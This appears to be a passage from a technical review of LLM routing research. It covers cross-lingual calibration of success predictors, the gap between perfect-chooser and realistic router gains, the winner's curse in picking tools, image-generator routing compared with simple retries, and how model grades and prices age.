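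Using internal states to find neighbours gave more useful matches than using embeddings, partly because the neighbours more often shared the new query's answer format (multiple choice or free text). On RouterBench, 76% of neighbours shared the format with embeddings, compared with nearly all with internal states. This helped mostly when the choice of tool took cost into account, and most of the improvement on RouterBench came from better predictions of cost. The format probably indicates how long an answer will be, and therefore what it will cost, more reliably than which model will be right.

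Averaged over the 13 weights on cost, most routers beat the best single model on unfamiliar queries. But the researchers also had to choose that single model using results from other datasets, and it was often a poor choice for the new one. Its average score on RouterBench, after subtracting cost, was 0.662, compared with 0.699 for a model chosen using the same datasets the queries came from. On SPROUT the figures were 0.758 and 0.787, and the best router on unfamiliar queries scored 0.783. Someone with a new kind of task may therefore gain more from grading a sample of it to find the model with the best average score than from a better router.

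### Miscalibration or missing information

A predictor can fail on new tasks because its probabilities are on the wrong scale or because it can't tell easy tasks from hard ones. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) help to separate these causes in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*. They translated 3,000 mathematics problems from English into nine other languages and collected five answers to each version from eight set-ups of open models. Success rates differed greatly between languages. For example, Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the test problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili.

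For routing, the researchers used Qwen3-4B's internal state after it had read a problem. A separate linear formula for each candidate model estimated that model's chance of success from this state. The researchers fitted one set of formulas to 2,100 problems in English and another to the same number of problems spread over all ten languages. A third version kept the English formulas but recalibrated each model's probabilities with a single curve, fitted to results in all ten languages.

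| Predictor | Brier score | AUROC | Router's success rate | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.181 | 0.684 | 80.8% | 33.7% |
| English only, recalibrated | 0.169 | 0.684 | 85.0% | 10.8% |
| Ten languages | 0.152 | 0.734 | 86.6% | 13.0% |
| No router, always the best average model | – | – | 85.9% | 0% |

The first two columns are averages over the nine languages other than English. Recalibration lowered the Brier score by 0.012, about two-fifths as much as training on ten languages did. Recalibration left the AUROC unchanged, but training on ten languages raised it, so that training added information missing from the English formulas about which problems were hard.

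Some of the remaining 0.017 must come from miscalibration by language rather than missing information, because a single curve per model can't correct probabilities that are much too high in Swahili and about right in French. Fitting a separate curve for each language would show how much.

Recalibration raised the router's success rate by 4.2 points, even though it did not reorder any model's problems, because the router compares probabilities across models and the English formulas overrated some models more than others. The router did not use cost in making the choices shown in the table, so the English router saved a large amount because it mistakenly chose cheaper models.

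The English router did worse than always using the model that did best on average, both before and after recalibration. The ten-language router did 0.7 points better than that baseline, but its 95% interval, from 84.8% to 88.3%, includes the baseline's 85.9%. Its clearer benefit was lower cost, as it saved 23% and solved 85.5% of the problems when its choices also took cost into account.

### What a perfect chooser could gain

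The table of results for RouterBench and SPROUT shows a large gap between the best single model and a perfect chooser. It would be easy to read this gap as the amount that better routers could gain. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) explain why it isn't, by separating three quantities:

- the gain of a chooser that sees which models answered correctly and picks one of them
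- the largest gain possible from the information available beforehand, such as the prompt
- the gain of an actual router on new questions

Each is no larger than the one before, and the third can be negative. The second is usually unknown, because a router that fails may have missed a pattern that a better router would find.

The researchers measured the first and third with eight small open models.

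| Benchmark | Best single model | Perfect chooser | Best router | Extra right answers from the router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 88.7% | 4 of 300 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 68.3% | 8 of 300 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 67.5% | 3 of 200 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 63.0% | 7 of 300 |

The best router achieved between 7.5% and 14.4% of the perfect chooser's gain. These figures may be too high, because the router was selected as the best of a dozen on the same test questions. When Shihab and colleagues adjusted for comparing 11 fixed choices and routers, the 95% interval for the best one's gain began at zero on every benchmark.

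Part of the perfect chooser's gain is luck. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives an example with ten tools that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If all ten try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A perfect chooser with hindsight gets credit for every such success, but an agent that has to pick one tool in advance succeeds 10% of the time whichever it picks, so a router has nothing to learn.

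To measure this effect, Chen used 30 recorded answers per question from each of 11 open models. The answers give each model's success rate on each question, and so the best possible result for an agent that commits to one model per question. A chooser that sees one answer from each model beat that result by 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On GSM8K, luck accounts for about an eighth of the chooser's 3-point lead over the best single model. The rest comes from differences between models that are detectable from 30 answers, though choosing the highest of 11 measured rates inflates that part too.

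Choosing between models gains less when the models are stronger. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, repeated the measurement on MATH-500 with two reasoning models and an older model, Llama 3.3 70B. The best single model, Nemotron Nano 9B, solved 96.1% of the problems. Choosing the best model for each problem would add an estimated 1.3 points at most, and choosing after seeing all three answers would add another 0.6. If a benchmark kept only one answer per model, a perfect chooser's measured score could fall anywhere between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which answers it kept. Running the 9B model three times was as likely to produce a right answer as running all three models once.

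In Shihab and colleagues' experiment, the models gave the same answer every time, so this kind of luck played no role, but lucky guesses still did. If four models guess independently on a question with four options, there is a 68% chance that at least one is right, and the prompt can't be used to predict which guess will be correct.

*Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) proposes running every option twice and giving credit only if the same option succeeds both times, which removes most of the luck. For the ten tools above, this lowers the 65% to 9.6%, close to the true 10%. However, it underestimates good but unreliable tools, since one that succeeds 90% of the time gets credit in only 81% of cases.

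Even after such corrections, choosing a model for each question could improve results somewhat. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers per question from 21 models on 16 benchmarks and corrected statistically for chance. They estimate that always choosing the model with the highest true success rate on each question would give an average success rate of 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for using the best single model on each benchmark. No router has access to those true rates, and most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that builds routers.

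LLMRouterBench is a larger comparison of actual routers, testing ten methods with 33 models on 21 datasets. Its averages, as quoted by Shihab and colleagues, are closer to their own results. The best single model scored 68.0, the best router 71.9 and the perfect chooser 91.6. Using the best model for each dataset, picked with hindsight, scored 73.1, so the routers again did worse than a good lookup table could. One published router scored 61.3, well below the best single model.

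The evidence on routers in commercial use is mixed. According to Shihab and colleagues, LLMRouterBench found that several commercial routers don't reliably beat simple baselines. By contrast, Arena's routers topped Arena's own leaderboard, though the first had only a small lead.

### Why the chosen tool disappoints

Choosing the tool with the highest prediction creates a bias even when no single prediction is biased. Suppose five generators all deserve a 3.5, and the estimates of their grades err independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each estimate is right on average. But the agent picks the highest, which is usually one that erred upward. The highest of five draws from a bell curve lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average, so

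average overestimate of the winner = 1.16 × 0.5 = 0.58

The agent expects a score of about 4.1 and gets 3.5. The choice has no regret because the tools are equally good, but an agent that requires at least a 4 would use the tool when it should have looked for an alternative.

The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, from 0.28 for two generators to 0.77 for ten. Four times as many grades would halve the errors and therefore the overestimate. The bias is smaller when the tools differ greatly in quality, because errors then have less effect on which one is chosen.

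Estimates of how well a perfect chooser could do are inflated because they take the highest of several noisy success rates on every question. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Fowler and colleagues found that it raised such estimates by up to 8.7% with ten or fewer answers per question.

There are two remedies. The agent can collect new grades for the winner and ignore the ones that made it win. It can also shrink the winner's lead, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) does when choosing among new versions of a system:

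expected true lead over the average = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the tools' true grades and e that of the errors. With s at 0.3 and e at 0.5, the multiplier is 0.26, and a measured lead of 0.6 becomes 0.16. For the five equal generators, s is 0 and the lead disappears. The agent has to estimate s, which it can do by subtracting e² from the variance of the measured grades, but five tools give only a rough estimate.

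### Routers for image generators

OctoT2I scored three points higher than its best generator, Flow-GRPO, but it both chooses among generators and makes up to four attempts, so either could explain the gain. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, tested retries alone. They used Flow-GRPO for every prompt, scored each image with the same vision model OctoT2I uses, and stopped at the first image that passed or after four attempts. This method scored 0.962 on GenEval, compared with OctoT2I's 0.96, and needed an average of 1.26 images per prompt.

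Retrying leaves little for routing to add. Xu and colleagues prove that if a system makes R images and a perfect checker picks the final one, choosing among generators can raise the success rate on a prompt by at most

(1 − success rate of the best average tool)^R − (1 − success rate of the best tool for the prompt)^R

Suppose these success rates are 60% and 80%. Switching to the better tool adds 20 points with one image per prompt but only 2.4 points with four, because the chance that all four images fail is just 2.6% for the first tool and 0.2% for the second. OctoT2I puts this limit between 0.7 and 2.9 points for its own set of generators.

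OctoT2I did use about 2.5 times less computation than retrying Flow-GRPO, because it sent easy prompts to generators that need less of it. This fits the earlier results on cost-aware image routing, where savings were easier to achieve than better images.

On T2I-CompBench++, which has longer prompts, retrying and OctoT2I also scored about the same across seven categories (0.621 and 0.619). But Xu and colleagues measured a higher starting score for Flow-GRPO than OctoT2I's developers had, so the gain from retrying was only about 60% of OctoT2I's. Most of the difference in gains came from complex prompts, where OctoT2I scored 0.430 and retrying scored 0.393. Routing may help on complex prompts, although the scores come from two separate papers.

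Regret also depends on what the grades measure. *DAK-UCB* (2026) points out that routers can return images that look too much alike if they pick generators only by how well each image matches its prompt. An agent that needs ten different poster ideas would have to count variety as part of quality.

### How grades and prices age

The experiment with held-out datasets changed the tasks but kept the same tools. In practice, tools change too. RouterBench includes grades for models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, and SPROUT includes grades for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These grades are still useful for comparing routing methods, but not for choosing a model now.

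A price change is the easier problem, because it doesn't affect quality. SPROUT lists GPT-4o at $10 per million output tokens and GPT-4o mini at $0.60, so a 500-token answer costs 0.5 cents from the first and 0.03 cents from the second. If a right answer is worth 5 cents, GPT-4o is the better choice only where its chance of success is at least 9.4 percentage points higher. If GPT-4o's price halves, 4.4 points are enough. The old grades remain valid, and the router needs only the new price and the length of the answers. SPROUT records lengths, so anyone can recalculate its costs. This doesn't work for a record that stores only a combined score for quality and cost.

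An update to the tool can make its old grades outdated. Suppose a generator passed 70% of 200 old posters, and an update raises its true pass rate to 80%. If the agent adds 20 new grades to the old record, the combined estimate will be about 71%. The new grades alone would give a better estimate. About 15 new grades are more accurate on average than the 200 old ones after a 10-point change, and about 53 are needed after a 5-point change. The agent seldom knows how large the change was, so it could give recent grades more weight and compare old and new grades after every announced update.

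A router may also keep avoiding a generator after it improves, because the router stops sending prompts to generators with poor grades and so gets no new grades for them. Declines are easier to detect because they soon lead to bad results. PerfGuard makes improvements easier to detect by including one randomly chosen generator in each comparison, but this means making some images with tools that probably won't win.
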